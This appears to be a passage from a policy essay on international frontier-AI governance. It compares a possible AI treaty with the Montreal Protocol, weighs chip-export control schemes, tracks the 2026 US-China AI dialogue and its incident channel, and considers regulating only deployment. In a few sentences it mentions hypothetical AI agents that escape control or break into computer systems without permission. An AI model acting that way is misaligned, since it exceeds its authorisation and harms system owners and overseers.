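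Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs. A non-member could keep trading if members found that it followed the rules anyway, which resembles certifying a whole country. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits made it better for each country to join once enough others had. Funding also encouraged countries to join. In 1990 members agreed on a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had joined the protocol.

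The same entry threshold would give the United States a veto over an AI treaty. The country has about 72% of the world's AI computing power, so the ratifying countries could not reach two-thirds without it. A threshold of 25% would let the treaty take effect without the United States, but would leave most frontier training outside it.

The American government wanted the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official estimate that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion from cutting CFCs, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country cut them. The government therefore had a strong reason to regulate without waiting for a rival. Nobody has a comparably firm estimate for AI, and the Trump administration believes that regulation would make the country lose its lead. Large chemical companies could also develop and sell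 substitutes for CFCs, whereas a frontier developer that has to hold back a powerful model may have nothing equivalent to sell.

Customs officers would also have more trouble with AI than with CFCs, which they can test for in a fridge. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. The proposed ban on goods with AI in their supply chain has the same problem, because a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car.

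### Chips for inspected countries

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes controlling the advanced chips that frontier training needs, rather than tracing finished goods. Domestic law would first require companies to submit a risk assessment before a large training run and data centres to report how customers use their chips, and could eventually let regulators decide whether a company may release a model. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these rules and inspect companies and data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant.

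The newest AI chips are well suited to international control. They make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so limits on them would leave most of the industry alone. Many of the steps in making them have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement would need only those governments. Countries also can't protect themselves for long by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. An inspector could detect smuggling by sending a chip a coded signal and timing the reply, since a chip moved to another continent would respond too late.

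The agreement would change the behaviour of importers most. Malaysia and Indonesia now have reason to compete for data centres by keeping their rules light, but neither could do so if both needed the agency's approval to get chips. Developers would then have one less way to escape regulation.

It would have much less influence on the United States. If Congress repealed the American safety rules, the other members would have to either ignore the violation or cut off the country that helps defend them and designs most AI chips. Belfield described frontier regulation as American government policy in September 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order behind much of it four months later.

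Belfield also expects China to stay outside the scheme because of its rivalry with the United States, American fears of spying and Chinese anger over existing chip controls. Chinese developers would go on training with domestic and older chips, and many of them publish their models. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme is less attractive if better algorithms reduce the need for computing power. This concern has since grown, because Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the compute.

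*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes starting with the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips. These countries would agree on legal limits to the computing power anyone may use for training, and AI hardware would report its use directly to an international agency. Countries that joined later would get technical help, and those that refused would lose access to the best chips. The plan would bring in the leading open-weight developers, but it requires the United States and China to agree to limit their most valuable technology before anyone else joins.

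The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports, though not for safety. On 16 November it announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres there, and companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Washington could require the importing country to have safety rules backed by inspections before it grants a licence. Under the current exemption, however, an American company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, however weak Malaysian regulation is.

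### Two governments instead of two hundred

All of these designs work badly without the United States, and supporters of regulation at the source might reply that this is a reason to concentrate on the United States and China. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while 200 have 19,900 pairwise relationships. Each of the two can watch the other closely and respond to cheating by dropping its own restraint. Countries outside the deal have too little computing power to undermine it soon. An agreement would also remove the main excuse for weak rules, that the rival has none.

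Arms control offers a good precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They let each other's inspectors visit their sites, and eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles in under four years. This made people across Europe safer, although their governments hadn't signed. A worldwide conference would probably have taken much longer to produce such a treaty, if it produced one at all.

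The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. A deal between two parties is easier to make than one between 200, but either party can end it alone. The other countries it protects have no vote on which dangers it covers or whether it continues.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk, so this reply can now be tested. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed before these talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

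| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade talks; Trump and Xi then agree on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 16 November 2026 | Washington announces new limits on chip exports |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and promise more cooperation on AI |

China and the United States count their AI talks differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the September talks the first AI dialogue, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described November's talks as the next round. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the American administration planned the inaugural talks for November. There seems to be no public report of a separate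 round in November.

The new AI dialogue between the US and China covers the right topics. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's generative AI rules don't require tests for those dangers, so even an informal exchange could improve how Chinese developers test their models.

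The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to warn each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission.

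Neither country's AI rules would usually require a report of such a break-in, so each government might have nothing to pass on unless a company volunteered the information. The channel also leaves out third countries. If an OpenAI agent broke into another Australian website, the announced terms would not require the United States to tell Australia. The two governments could fix this with little effort by promising to warn any country affected by an incident.

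The Shenzhen meeting added little that outsiders can check. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and that China had threatened countermeasures against the new chip limits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect those limits, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to strain relations further. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen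 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Supporters of a deal between two governments are right that such talks can begin quickly. Trump and Xi went from agreeing to talk to agreeing on an incident channel in about four months. But nothing they have announced places a binding duty on a developer, so their announcements add nothing to safety coverage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he still saw value in talks that help both sides understand the risks.

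### Governing deployment instead

If none of these proposals works without the developer states, deployer states could leave frontier development to them and regulate only the domestic use of AI. Anton Leicht's criticism of middle powers lends some support to this option. He considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, and he lists attempts to slow AI progress as one of three harmful ways countries might react to falling behind, along with dependence on China and economic collapse.

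His own priority is access to American chips and models. He argues that any realistic plan for a country friendly with the United States involves importing one or the other, and he thinks governments should work out what they can offer in return before their position gets worse. His example of a country that did this well is the United Arab Emirates, which had money to buy chips and energy to run them, and persuaded Washington to change its export rules. On this view, a government that uses its influence to impose a testing duty on OpenAI has less left to bargain for chips, whereas rules on local hospitals and banks use up much less of it.

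Leicht argues persuasively that a middle-sized country can rarely enforce duties that would delay a model or change how a company trains it, and that it may lose something by trying. But his alternative also depends on the US government. Before the order on Fable 5, he warned that the United States could attach conditions to the use of its models, and a country that has organised its hospitals and factories around them would find those conditions hard to refuse.

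Governments that still want some influence over developers can respond that evaluation and reporting are different from limits on training. Both can be undemanding enough for a developer to accept, as voluntary testing in Britain and OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for a reporting duty in Australia suggest. Australians would not have learned about the Medicare breach through rules on deployment alone.

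Deployer states that write reporting rules early may also influence the developer states. If the United States and China want their incident channel to work, they will need to define a serious incident and decide how fast a company must report it. Officials often borrow from existing rules, and companies would probably support a definition they already use in the European Union or Australia. A deployer state that has a workable definition by then could influence American law in a way that threatening OpenAI with a fine could not.
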